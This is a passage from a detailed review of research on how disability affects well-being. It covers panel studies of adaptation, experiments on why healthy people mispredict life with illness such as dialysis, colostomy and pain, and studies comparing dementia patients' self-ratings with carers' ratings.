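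Hiller's objection is strong, because disability often doesn't last. *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being*, by Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues (2018), cites an earlier finding from the British panel that only a small proportion of working-age people who become disabled stay disabled for long. But it may not explain the whole result. If nearly all the men had got well, their satisfaction with their health should have recovered too, and it didn't. Ta also says the first of Pagán-Rodríguez's studies found full adaptation among men who had remained disabled for six years or more.

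In *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025) tested whether it matters that some people recover from the disability itself. They followed more than 3,500 older Europeans who went from having no difficulty with basic activities of daily living to having difficulty with at least one. People with a short-term disability returned, on average, to their earlier level of well-being. Those whose disability persisted declined markedly and adapted much less. A study that mixes the two groups will therefore report more adaptation than people with lasting disabilities experience.

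The men's ages may also have helped. *The Effect of Disability Onset Across the Adult Life Span* (Infurna and Wiest, 2018) used the same German panel, but with 4,372 men and women whose average age was 60. On average their life satisfaction fell substantially and stayed down. But people who became disabled between 40 and 64 were less likely to show a fall, and more likely to recover, than those who became disabled earlier or later. Pagán-Rodríguez left out everyone over 58, and so excluded one of the groups that adapts least.

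According to Hiller, the 2012 study found no significant difference between the men's life satisfaction three years before onset and five years after it. The study therefore could not rule out a full recovery, but it did not show one.

Most of the other evidence supports Lucas on lasting disability. Ta reports that a replication in a Swiss panel produced similar results. Hiller reports that in the Australian panel that Jones and colleagues used, life satisfaction fell sharply at onset and did not recover during the study. Probably, many people recover after a mild or temporary disability, and the average person with a severe and lasting one regains some or none of the lost satisfaction. Recovery also varies a lot from person to person. Boyce and Wood, in *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation*, found that people who were agreeable before they became disabled regained more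 of their life satisfaction, and faster.

These findings mostly concern life satisfaction, and other measures may not match it. In Kohler and Vanhoutte's study, life satisfaction fell by 0.11 standard deviations at the onset of disability, while a measure of depression worsened by 0.27. But researchers who sampled the momentary mood of dialysis patients found them hardly less happy than healthy people.

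### Averages across conditions

Hiller's is the broadest review of this research. It covers studies since 2000 that compared disabled and non-disabled people in general, and a sample of studies on 13 specific conditions. Its main conclusions are that disabled people have lower well-being on average, that the difference lasts, and that disabled people in wealthy countries still typically live good lives.

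The evidence for lower average well-being is hard to dismiss. One study found a gap in all 21 European countries it covered. Even in Finland, where disabled people did best, their emotional well-being was about half a standard deviation below average. The panels offer less evidence of good lives than the surveys in the previous section. Neither Lucas nor Jones and colleagues gave absolute levels. British people who had been severely disabled for four years or more averaged 4.16 on the 7-point scale, just above the midpoint of 4. An outsider would be wrong to expect them, on average, to be either miserable or as satisfied as everybody else.

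Hiller also judged whether each study of a particular condition supported the Mere Difference View, which holds that disability does not by itself make a person worse off. Of 20 studies, 14 counted against it, four supported it and two were unclear. We shouldn't read much into this tally, because several of the 14 measured health-related quality of life, which partly reflects the impairment itself. One of the four supporting results is a review that found good overall quality of life among people with schizophrenia but didn't compare them with anyone else, the same mistake Hiller found in other people's work.

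The result for spinal cord injury is firmer because it rests on Dijkers's meta-analysis. An older study gives an idea of the size of the gap in life satisfaction. People aged 40 and over with spinal cord injuries averaged 10.76 on an index from 0 to 18, compared with 13.2 in a general sample of adults. Neither result comes from following people from before their injury to after it, but both agree with the panel studies.

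Some disabilities present from birth are the main exception to the general pattern. Two studies of adults with spina bifida and one of adults with cerebral palsy found that they were about as satisfied with their lives as other adults. One explanation is that they built their plans and preferences around the bodies they had. A person who has never walked has no life as a runner to give up, unlike someone who loses the ability to run at 40 after 25 years of running.

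The exception does not hold for every congenital disability. A meta-analysis that Hiller cites found that children and teenagers with cerebral palsy had much lower quality of life than others their age. People with moderate to complex congenital heart disease also had reduced quality of life. In one study, half of the people with spina bifida had died by age 28.5, so surveys of adults leave out many of those who were most ill. No large study has pooled congenital disabilities, and panel studies can't measure how much they reduce quality of life because there is no period before the disability to compare with.

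Hiller acknowledges that the review is narrative rather than systematic, because the literature is so large and mixed, and that its main search covered only Western countries. A separate study of 27 low- and middle-income countries found reduced well-being at rates comparable to those in richer countries. Elizabeth Barnes, whose claims about the evidence Hiller criticised, has since examined the studies herself and is less convinced that they agree. In *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Hiller wonders whether it is worth asking how disability as a whole affects well-being, given how much conditions differ.

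*An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (2024) followed 3,724 Australians who reported a disability in 2011 for up to ten years. Their scores took four different paths, which an average would hide. About 33% had high scores throughout, 36.5% had low scores throughout, 18.9% improved from a middling level, and 11.6% started high and got worse. People with psychosocial or physical disabilities were more likely to be in the low group, as were people in poverty.

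The study concludes that the disability paradox doesn't hold, because the people who did well had fewer disabilities and more money. This is a weak test of the paradox. The scores measure health-related quality of life, so people with fewer impairments will score higher almost automatically. The study didn't ask outsiders what they expected. It also has no ratings from before people became disabled, so it can't show what they had lost.

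Its most useful numbers are about how often disability comes and goes. Of people with one disabling condition, 25% reported none at the next interview and 29% reported more than one. The share reporting none was 34% in the high group and 11% in the low group, so some of the people who seem to live well with a disability no longer had it.

### Ableism and impairment

Suppose disabled people do lose half a standard deviation of life satisfaction. To try to find out how much of this comes from their bodies and how much from the way other people treat them, researchers often control for social circumstances. They estimate how large the gap would be if disabled and non-disabled people had the same jobs, incomes and so on.

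Employment and income explained only a small part of the loss in Lucas's data and 35–41% of it in Poole's. Longer lists of circumstances, including past adversity and social support, explained more. Such factors accounted for 74% of the difference in rates of poor psychological health in a study of Australians aged 15 to 29, and 73% of the difference in well-being in a British study.

The 73% and the other 27% do not correspond to ableism and impairment. Two women might lose their jobs after a spinal injury, one because her office has steps and no ramp, the other because she was a roofer. Both would appear in the data as unemployed with a lower income, and the statistical model would treat their losses the same way, although a ramp would have saved only the first woman's job. Hiller gives an example from personal experience. Chronic migraine sometimes rules out going to social events, and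 no change in society could fully accommodate that. A survey would record it as a lack of social contact.

Controlling for work and income therefore removes some of the harm that impairment does, but it doesn't remove all the effects of ableism. Panel survey questions about jobs and income don't cover strangers who stare, doctors who don't listen or buses that a wheelchair user can't board, so the effects of these end up in the unexplained 27%. Hiller treats that remainder as some support for the view that impairment itself lowers well-being, but it is poor support, because a survey with more questions might have shrunk it further.

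Pain and poor sleep are better evidence that the condition itself lowers well-being. Hiller found that both play a significant part in lowering well-being in multiple sclerosis, spinal cord injury and rheumatoid arthritis. A society can make pain worse by treating it badly, but it would be strange to say that prejudice causes all the pain of an inflamed joint. In the 21-country study, low energy accounted for more of the gap than work or social contacts did. This is weaker evidence because the study counted people as disabled if illness hampered their daily activities, and illness often causes tiredness.

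The same study has some of the best evidence on the other side. The gap was smaller in wealthier countries with more generous social support. A spinal cord injury does the same thing to the body in Finland as it does anywhere else, so differences that large between countries suggest that policy and attitudes matter a great deal. (The mix of conditions that people report may differ between countries too, so this isn't a clean comparison either.)

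Ableism could also contribute to the loss by shaping what people want. Hiller accepts that people raised in a society that prizes independence and physical ability may form ambitions that a later disability frustrates, and that they would adapt more easily if they had been raised with different values, but doubts that this explains the whole loss. Researchers can't test this with the existing panels, because everyone in them formed their preferences in such a society.

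## Experiments on why healthy people mispredict life with illness or disability

Panel surveys measure how much life satisfaction people lose when they become disabled, but not how much anyone expected them to lose. To measure how wrong outsiders are, researchers need a forecast and an outcome on the same scale. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) reports both for people with kidney failure.

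### What dialysis patients felt and what healthy people expected

The 49 patients spent about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that cleaned their blood. Riis and colleagues paired each of them with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, usually once every 90 minutes. At each beep, they rated the mood they had been in just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients gave 39 ratings on average, and healthy people gave 43.

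After the week ended, everyone read a description of a dialysis patient's life, imagined living it, and estimated how much of their time they would spend in each mood. The researchers told most of the healthy people to imagine that they had been on dialysis for at least a year. The patients also estimated what their moods would be if they had never had kidney trouble.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
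|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| The same week, from memory | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A typical week, estimated at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining the dialysis patient's life | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | (not asked) |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about a point and to leave them feeling slightly bad on average. The patients' moods were pleasant on average and only 0.13 below those of the healthy group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The description doesn't seem to have been too gloomy, because the patients who read it gave almost the same estimate as for their own typical week.

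The dialysis patients also overestimated how much happier good health would make them. They thought they would be half a point happier if they had never been ill, which would have made them happier than the healthy people were. Riis and colleagues suspect that they imagined the joy of being cured rather than the ordinary moods of someone who has always been well. The patients apparently didn't realize how little they would notice their health if they had always had it.

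The study had only 49 pairs, too few to show that dialysis has no effect on mood. Its data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3, but even that would be less than a third of the drop that healthy people expected, so the small sample hardly weakens the finding that they overestimated it. Participants also sometimes rated how they felt about their lives as a whole, on a scale from −3 to 3. Patients averaged 1.1 and healthy people 1.3. These ratings were too few and too scattered to rule out a loss of half a point, which is about what the British panel found for severe disability, so the study doesn't contradict the lasting losses in the panels.

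Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, which is more worrying. Riis and colleagues gave a short mood questionnaire to 126 of those who declined, and the 79% who answered averaged 0.74, almost the same as the participants. This is reassuring about mood, but many of the patients who were asked said that the treatment had left them too tired to fill it in, and tiredness is one of the main ways dialysis might affect a person's week. The study found no difference in tiredness between patients and healthy people, which is hard to believe of dialysis patients in general.

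A later study suggests the tiredness is real. Kallem, Alghwiri and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, used an automated telephone system to question 156 dialysis patients four times a day for a week. They compared the hours after dialysis with the same hours on other days. After dialysis, sleepiness and fatigue were 0.51 points higher on a 7-point scale, about as much as they normally rose between waking and bedtime. Positive mood was 0.22 points lower and negative mood 0.12 points higher. Patients felt less happy and more irritable, but their sadness and anxiety did not change reliably.

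These results fit with those of Riis and colleagues better than they first appear to. The handheld computers also beeped on dialysis days, so the average of 0.70 should already include the bad hours, except for any beeps that exhausted patients ignored. Kallem and colleagues found that positive mood dropped by 4% of the scale's range, whereas healthy people had expected a drop of about 26% of the range on their scale. The two figures measure different things, because Kallem and colleagues compared patients' dialysis days with their days off and would have missed any harm that kidney failure does all week. They also had no healthy comparison group, and every patient had screened positive for significant pain, fatigue or depression. An outsider who pictures a dialysis patient as exhausted may be right about the hours after treatment but wrong to assume the whole week is like that.

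### Whether patients mean the same thing by their ratings

Repeated mood reports reduce errors of memory, but they don't rule out response shift. A patient whose standards have fallen might call a mood "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubted this was happening but could not rule it out. They cite their group's earlier finding that the gap between patients and outsiders grew when the points on the scale were defined more clearly. If vague labels were producing the gap, clearer ones should have narrowed it.

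*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a more direct test of whether patients simply give more generous ratings. People with diabetes or emphysema (a lung disease that causes breathlessness) and people without these illnesses rated 26 circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. They then rated life with one of the two illnesses on a scale from 0 to 100. Patients rated their own illness higher than healthy people did, but they didn't rate the other misfortunes higher. They also ranked their illness as less severe, relative to the other circumstances, than healthy people did. Generous ratings can't explain this difference in ranking, because adding ten points to everything leaves the order unchanged.

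The ranking is good evidence that patients and outsiders disagree about the illness. It doesn't settle who is right, since a patient might play down an illness out of pride or habit. Loewenstein and Ubel also tested for this by telephoning people with Parkinson's disease. They told half of them that the call came from their own clinic, and half that it came from university researchers surveying local people. Average life satisfaction was the same in both groups. (Ubel's earlier reply to Koch gave the impression that the levels differed. In the 2008 account, the groups differed in how closely people's satisfaction with life followed their satisfaction with their health.) So people with Parkinson's disease don't seem to overstate their satisfaction to their doctors in particular, though they could be overstating it to everybody.

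Response shift does happen. Loewenstein and Ubel report that older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people do, so they report less decline than they otherwise would. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a 2005 review by Ubel's group, concludes both that patients misreport their well-being and that healthy people mispredict it. Patients' misreporting doesn't by itself make the disability paradox an illusion, because people can report their well-being as worse than it is as well as better. In the dialysis study, healthy people remembered their mood during the week as 0.23 points worse than it had been, while patients remembered theirs accurately. People who underrate their own moods probably underrate other people's too, which could account for a small part of the 1.08-point gap between the healthy people's forecast and the patients' measured mood.

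Patients and healthy people may also have different illnesses in mind. A man with mild emphysema may be thinking of getting out of breath on the stairs, while a healthy person pictures an oxygen tank. *It must be awful for them* suggests that patients may see a bigger difference between mild and severe conditions than healthy people do. If so, it would be too simple to say that either group misjudges the value of illnesses in general.

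None of these tests deals with a change in priorities. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* lists several ways in which people adapt to poor health. They learn skills, such as walking with a stick, and replace football with a sport that is easier on the knees. They may also give more weight to other parts of life, or expect less of themselves. Learning to walk with a stick clearly improves a person's life, so the higher rating that follows is not a mistake. Lower expectations are harder to judge, because the person may feel better about a life that has not improved in any other way. Checking how people use a 0–100 scale can't separate lowered expectations from improvements like learning a skill, since someone who expects less may use the scale as before.

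### Thinking too much about the condition

If patients' ratings are mostly sincere and roughly accurate, the main error lies in the forecasts. The best-known explanation is the focusing illusion, though its standard demonstration did not involve disability. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in California. Some rated their own lives from −5 to 5, and others estimated how a student at one of the other universities who shared their values and interests would answer.

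Californians and Midwesterners were equally satisfied with their lives, but students in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied, by about 0.6 points. The students were right that Californians liked their weather better, but wrongly thought that weather made much difference to overall life satisfaction. They also rated climate as more important when judging someone in the other region than when judging someone in their own, which suggests that the contrast had drawn their attention to it.

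Schkade and Kahneman thought outsiders make the same mistake about paraplegia and may also imagine *becoming* paraplegic when asked about *being* paraplegic.

To test this, they asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never known a paraplegic thought bad moods were more common than good ones, by 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought good moods were far more common, by 53% to 20%. Schkade and Kahneman called the results "unequivocal". The difference is clear, but its cause is uncertain, because students who know a paraplegic also know more about wheelchairs, how people recover from the shock, and that person's temperament. Any theory that outsiders are ignorant would predict the same result, whether or not attention plays a part.

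A better test is to make people think about the rest of life and see whether their forecasts improve. This works for small events. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that football fans made less extreme forecasts of how a game would affect their happiness when they first thought about other things going on in their lives. But *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) reports that when Ubel's group tried a wide range of such exercises for disability, they lowered healthy people's estimates of patients' quality of life instead of raising them.

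People probably do focus too much on a disability when they imagine having one, but getting them to think about the rest of life hasn't corrected their forecasts. One possible reason is that paralysis affects shopping, sex, travel and work, whereas a lost football game doesn't change the rest of the week. A person who considers each part of life in turn may keep finding more that a disability would make worse. This result is strong evidence against the focusing illusion as the main explanation for these mispredictions. Riis and colleagues, who include Ubel and Loewenstein, also consider the focusing illusion the less plausible explanation.

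### Underestimating one's own ability to cope

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, proposed that people forget how good they are at making themselves feel better. After a setback, people find reasons why it wasn't their fault, or why they never wanted what they failed to get. The paper calls these habits the psychological immune system. It argues that the system works best when people don't notice it, so they leave it out when they predict how long they will be unhappy.

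Their six studies covered more than a thousand people and six kinds of bad news: a breakup, denial of academic tenure, an election defeat, unflattering personality feedback, a story about a child's death, and rejection by an employer. In the breakup study, students who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and the researchers compared their answers with those of students whose relationships had ended two months earlier. In all six studies, people expected their unhappiness to last longer than it did.

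That alone doesn't show that people neglect their ability to cope. Gilbert and colleagues list five other causes of the same error. People may picture the wrong event, hold mistaken theories about feelings, or exaggerate to brace themselves. They may also start from their first reaction and not allow enough for the passage of time, or think only about the event in question. So the researchers also compared situations in which bad news would be easy to explain away with situations in which it would not. Forecasters expected to feel bad for equally long in both. This result supports neglect of coping specifically, because people who foresaw their own excuses would have expected to recover faster when excuses were easy to find.

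None of the six events was an illness or a disability. People may find it easier to decide that an employer was foolish than to explain away a severed spinal cord. Levine (2012) argues more broadly that the overestimates in this literature combine several types of error that most studies don't separate, and that people may have more insight into their future feelings than the literature suggests.

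A study of kidney transplants also shows that neglect of coping can't be the whole explanation. In the study, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people on a waiting list predicted their quality of life a year later with and without a transplant. Those who were still waiting after a year reported a better quality of life than they had predicted, as Gilbert's theory implies. But those who had received a kidney reported a worse one than they had predicted. People don't need to console themselves about a successful transplant, so some other error must have made their predictions too high.

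The transplant study compared patients' forecasts with their own later reports, and all of the patients were already ill when they made the forecasts. Differences in temperament between patients and healthy people therefore can't explain the result.

### Failing to foresee adaptation

A simpler explanation for both halves of the transplant result is that people don't foresee how far they will adapt, whether to a new kidney or to dialysis. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) counts the fading of good feelings as adaptation too.

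Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005), in *Disability and Sunshine*, tested whether drawing people's attention to adaptation would improve their predictions. In the exercise, as Loewenstein and Ubel describe it, healthy people recalled good and bad events from their own past. They considered whether their feelings about each event had strengthened or weakened over time, and whether its long-term effect had been larger or smaller than they would have predicted. They then gave higher ratings to quality of life with paraplegia or a below-the-knee amputation.

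Thinking about the rest of life had lowered people's estimates and thinking about adaptation raised them, so ignorance of adaptation is the best supported of the three explanations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who has just spent ten minutes recalling how they got over things can probably guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Higher estimates also aren't necessarily accurate. Given the losses that the German and British panels found, a person who concluded from the exercise that everybody adapts fully to paraplegia would be overestimating adaptation.

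The exercise changed people's estimates of quality of life but not what they were willing to give up to avoid a disability. In a later experiment that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people considered paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain. Some said what risk of death they would accept for a cure, and others how many years of life they would give up. Those who had done the adaptation exercise first gave much the same answers as those who hadn't. Loewenstein and Ubel think this is because people care about more than their mood. A woman may believe that she would be cheerful in a wheelchair and still badly want to walk. Alternatively, the exercise may have changed what people said about happiness without changing what they expected.

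### A formula for the error

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin put the idea into a formula. They call the error projection bias, and define it as the tendency to exaggerate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. People know which way their tastes will change, but underestimate by how much. In its simplest form:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility judged with today's tastes

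Utility here means how good an experience is for the person at the time. Loewenstein and colleagues write predicted utility as ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′), where *c* is the experience, *s* is the state the person will be in, and *s′* is the state they are in now. α runs from 0 to 1 and measures the strength of the bias. At 0 the person predicts correctly, and at 1 they assume their tastes won't change at all. In one of the paper's examples, the experience is being a dialysis patient, and the state is how used to it the person is.

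Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's life is worth 8 out of 10 to her while she is healthy. With a disability she has adapted to, it would be worth 7. With the same disability and no adaptation, it would be worth 3. If her α is 0.75, her forecast of life after she has adapted is

0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 3 = 1.75 + 2.25 = 4

She expects to fall from 8 to 4 but would really fall only to 7. She is right to expect a loss, and she knows she would adapt somewhat, since otherwise she would have forecast a 3. Her error is that she gives only a quarter of the weight in her forecast to how she would feel after adapting.

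The best evidence for the formula comes from short-term changes, in which researchers can observe both states. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry. Among workers who expected to be full, 26% of those who were full when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those who were hungry. Among workers who expected to be hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who were full. Their hunger when choosing should not have made a difference, but it did, even though they had been hungry and full every day of their lives. If we treat these shares as a rough measure of taste, α is about 0.3 for the hungry workers who expected to be full and 0.4 for the full workers who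 expected to be hungry.

A similar error appears when people judge someone else. Researchers gave some people a coffee mug. The owners wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without a mug would pay only $1.85. Owners guessed on average that the others would pay $3.93, more than twice the true figure, and non-owners guessed that owners would charge $4.39. Both groups adjusted in the right direction from their own price, but by only about half the actual difference. Outsiders judging a disabled person's life may also underestimate how much that person's view differs from their own.

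α can't be calculated exactly from the dialysis data, because nobody measured the mood of people who had just started treatment, but the data do limit its possible values. The true mood figure was 0.70, the forecast was −0.38, and the lowest possible score was −2. If projection bias caused the whole error, α must have been at least 0.4. It would be 0.4 if new patients' mood was −2, and higher if their mood was better.

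The formula also accounts for the patients' mistake about health. They were used to illness, so they judged a healthy life partly by their current tastes, which would make health a thrill. But because α can take any value between 0 and 1, the formula fits any forecast between the two extremes, and it doesn't explain why people give their future tastes too little weight. Neglect of coping or the focusing illusion could produce the same numbers. The formula would fail if people got the direction of change wrong, as they seem to do with noise. Loewenstein and colleagues mention that people expect to get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it.

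### Colostomies, memory and hope

If outsiders misjudge a condition because they have never lived with it, people who have lived with it and recovered should judge it better. Researchers can test this with people who have had a colostomy, an operation in which surgeons bring the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Some of these patients later have the operation reversed.

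*Misremembering colostomies?* surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, and 567 members of the public. Everyone answered a time trade-off question, which asks how much of their remaining life a person would give up to be rid of a condition. A person who would give up more places a lower value on life with the condition. Former patients placed a much lower value on life with a colostomy than current patients did.

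The title suggests that former patients had forgotten how well they had coped. Projection bias would produce the same result, since someone who has become used to normal bowel function judges life with a colostomy partly by the preferences of a person without one. In both cases, first-hand experience would do little to correct the outsider's error, because its effect fades. The former patients may also have remembered correctly and really been more miserable.

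In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) give some reason to take that possibility seriously. They followed 71 people who had just received a colostomy or a similar operation on the small bowel. The operation was permanent for 30 of them and potentially reversible for the other 41. Whether surgeons can reverse it depends mostly on anatomy, so patients' personalities should have little to do with which group they are in.

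| Average rating | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The people with the worse prognosis became happier, while those who could hope for a reversal did not. Leaks and other symptoms bothered both groups equally. Smith and colleagues suggest that people put off the painful work of accepting a loss while it might still be reversed. Hoping may also keep them thinking about the life they are missing.

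If this is right, people don't adapt automatically as time passes. It also changes how we should read *Misremembering colostomies?*, because every former patient in that survey had a colostomy that turned out to be reversible, and so may have belonged to the group that adapts least. Their low valuations could then be fairly accurate memories of a bad time, and current patients, many of whom presumably had permanent colostomies, would be describing a different experience.

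*Happily Hopeless* is a small study. Only 33 people gave usable ratings at both the beginning and the end, 14 of them with reversible colostomies. Smith and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed only these people, so changes in who responded did not create it. But surgeons had reversed the operation for 13 patients by the six-month survey, and the researchers dropped those patients' later ratings. The reversible group at six months therefore consisted of people who were still waiting. Some may have been unhappy because of complications or a postponed operation, rather than because hope in general prevents people from adapting. Cancer was also much more common in the permanent group, and although the researchers adjusted for it, relief at having survived might have raised some of that group's ratings.

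### Pain, which outsiders underrate

Healthy people don't expect every condition to be worse than it is. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with pain rated life with pain as worse than people without pain did. The researchers had predicted this because pain has no clear outward sign, so they expected healthy people to underestimate it. People who see a wheelchair or a dialysis machine can imagine the worst, but they often can't tell that someone has chronic back pain.

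Projection bias is a different explanation. If pain wears people down over the years instead of becoming easier to bear, a healthy person who judges it by their current tastes will expect it to be milder than it turns out to be. On either explanation, outsiders who raised all their quality-of-life estimates to correct for the disability paradox would make their estimates for people in pain less accurate.

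## Paired ratings of quality of life in old age and dementia

In most of the studies so far, outsiders judged people they had never met. A daughter who has looked after her father for five years knows his habits and what he cares about, so she ought to judge his life better than a stranger who has only read a description of it. To test this, researchers give father and daughter the same questionnaire about his life and compare their answers. In this paired design both people rate the same life, which Gerhart's emergency staff and spinal injury survivors did not. The comparison shows how far father and daughter disagree but not which of them is right.

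The proxy's instructions matter too. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) distinguish asking a daughter for her own view of her father's life from asking her to predict how he would answer (*Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference*). His answer can show that her prediction was wrong, but if she gives her own view, she may know that he would answer differently and think he is mistaken.

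### Doctors' ratings and decisions about treatment

Uhlmann and Pearlman (1991), in *Perceived quality of life and preferences for life-sustaining treatment in older adults*, examined whether ratings of older patients' quality of life were associated with views about prolonging their lives. According to *Going beyond “bad news”*, a review of research on futile care, doctors' estimates of a patient's quality of life were significantly associated with their attitudes to life-sustaining treatment for that patient, but the patients' own ratings did not appear to be associated with the treatment they wanted.

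The doctors' estimates may not have shaped their attitudes, because a doctor who expects a patient to die soon may both rate the patient's life lower and see less point in treatment. The result for patients matters more, because it means that even an accurate rating of someone's quality of life is a poor guide to whether they want treatment. Similarly, in the French survey of locked-in syndrome, half of the people who rated their lives as good did not want doctors to resuscitate them. A doctor who infers a patient's wishes from the patient's quality of life can therefore make two mistakes: underrating the life, and assuming that people with a low quality of life don't want to be kept alive.

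### How far carers and people with dementia disagree

Researchers have collected far more paired ratings for dementia than for most conditions. Engel and colleagues pooled 96 studies containing 635 comparisons. The most common questionnaire, the QOL-AD, has 13 questions on matters such as physical health, marriage and household chores, and is scored from 13 to 52. In the 67 studies where proxies gave their own view, patients rated their quality of life at 34.7 on average, and proxies rated it at 30.4.

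Individual studies found gaps of a similar size. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, which covered 1,330 pairs in several European countries, self-ratings averaged 33.2 and carers' ratings averaged 29.8. The gap was wider in *Quality of Life Assessments in Individuals With Young-Onset Dementia and Their Caregivers*, a small study of people who developed dementia unusually early. Their self-ratings averaged 35.7, compared with 29.0 from their carers.

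Across all the questionnaires, proxies who gave their own view rated patients' lives about half a standard deviation (0.53) below the patients' own ratings, while proxies who tried to predict the patients' answers were only 0.25 below. Engel and colleagues conclude that the wording of the question affects the gap. That is probably true, but these two averages are poor evidence for it because the two kinds of instruction were mostly used with different questionnaires. More than half of the prediction results came from versions of the DEMQOL, while most of the own-view results came from the QOL-AD.

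DEMQOL is also the one questionnaire on which proxies seemed to rate patients' lives higher than the patients did, by 94.3 to 92.2. This is probably an artefact of the scoring. The patients' version has 28 scored questions and the proxies' version has 31, each worth up to four points, so a proxy's total can be higher even if the ratings are lower. If the studies used the standard scoring, patients scored about 76% of the way up their range and proxies about 68%. On DEMQOL-U, which converts the answers to a common scale with a maximum of 1, patients scored slightly higher than proxies (0.74 against 0.69).

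Two studies give a cleaner comparison because they asked carers both to predict the patients' answers and to give their own view. In Bosboom and colleagues (2012), patients' ratings averaged 34.7 on the QOL-AD, carers' predictions averaged 32.1, and carers' own ratings averaged 29.5. About half of the 5.2-point gap between patients' ratings and carers' own ratings therefore arose because carers underestimated what patients would say. The other half was disagreement that the carers knew about, since they expected patients to give higher ratings than their own. Leontjevas and colleagues (2016) found much the same split on the EuroQol health questionnaire.

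Telling carers how patients rate their own lives might correct the half of the gap that comes from bad prediction, but it would do little about the disagreement carers already know about. Some of that disagreement may come from different points of comparison. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with others their age, while carers compared them with how they used to be. A man who thinks he is doing well for 84 and a wife who thinks he is doing badly compared with how he was at 70 could both be right.

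Carers' ratings are also inaccurate in a way that the average gap doesn't show. Engel and colleagues pooled a measure of agreement within pairs and got 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1 where anything below 0.5 counts as poor. With agreement this low, adding the average gap of four points to every carer's rating would correct the average but leave many individual ratings badly wrong. Buchholz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Health‐related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia*, object that studies usually report such summary statistics without showing which questions individual pairs disagree about.

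### What makes the gap larger

The severity of dementia has the clearest effect on the gap. When proxies gave their own view, the gap was 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe, though the last figure comes from only four comparisons.

The carer's own state probably also matters. Engel and colleagues cite earlier work that linked the disagreement to carers' mood and to how burdened they feel by caring, but too few of the 96 studies reported mood or burden for them to test this. An exhausted husband may rate his wife's life partly by how his own is going. Depression in the patient could instead reduce the disagreement, by lowering the patient's rating so that it is closer to the carer's.

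If strain on relatives were the main cause of the gap, professional carers should be more accurate. The evidence on this is mixed. Engel and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gap for professionals than for relatives when both gave their own view (0.45 against 0.56). *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses' ratings agreed more closely than relatives' ratings with the self-ratings of people living at home in Japan. But *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) found no overall difference between staff and family ratings in pooled data on 1,290 residents. Staff can also be under strain, and the same study found that their ratings varied with how distressed they were.

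### Whether people with dementia notice their own decline

The obvious objection to all these results is that dementia can damage a person's ability to notice its effects. A man who has forgotten that he can't cook any more may say he manages well at home. His daughter, who has thrown out the burnt pans, knows he can't cook and will rate his life lower.

If this objection is right, we would expect the gap to grow with severity, as it does. We would also expect the results from the EuroQol, which includes questions about things other people can observe, such as walking and washing. On its three-level version, where 1 is full health, the gap averaged 0.17 when proxies gave their own view. If a patient and his daughter disagree about whether he can wash himself, one of them has the facts wrong, and it may well be the patient.

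But the gap already exists in mild dementia, when most people can still think about their situation and answer questions about it. Engel and colleagues also cite evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their quality of life reliably, and a study in which cognitive impairment was not the main reason for the disagreement. Reliable ratings count against the idea that patients answer at random, but they could still be wrong, since a man who has forgotten about the burnt pans might give the same cheerful answer every week.

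The young-onset study is harder to reconcile with the objection. Patients and carers gave the same median score on the EuroQol, so there was no sign that patients overlooked their physical limitations. The two groups disagreed most about social and psychological well-being. The study was small, and the pooled EuroQol results favor the objection, so it shows only that patients' and carers' ratings can differ even when patients are aware of their physical decline.

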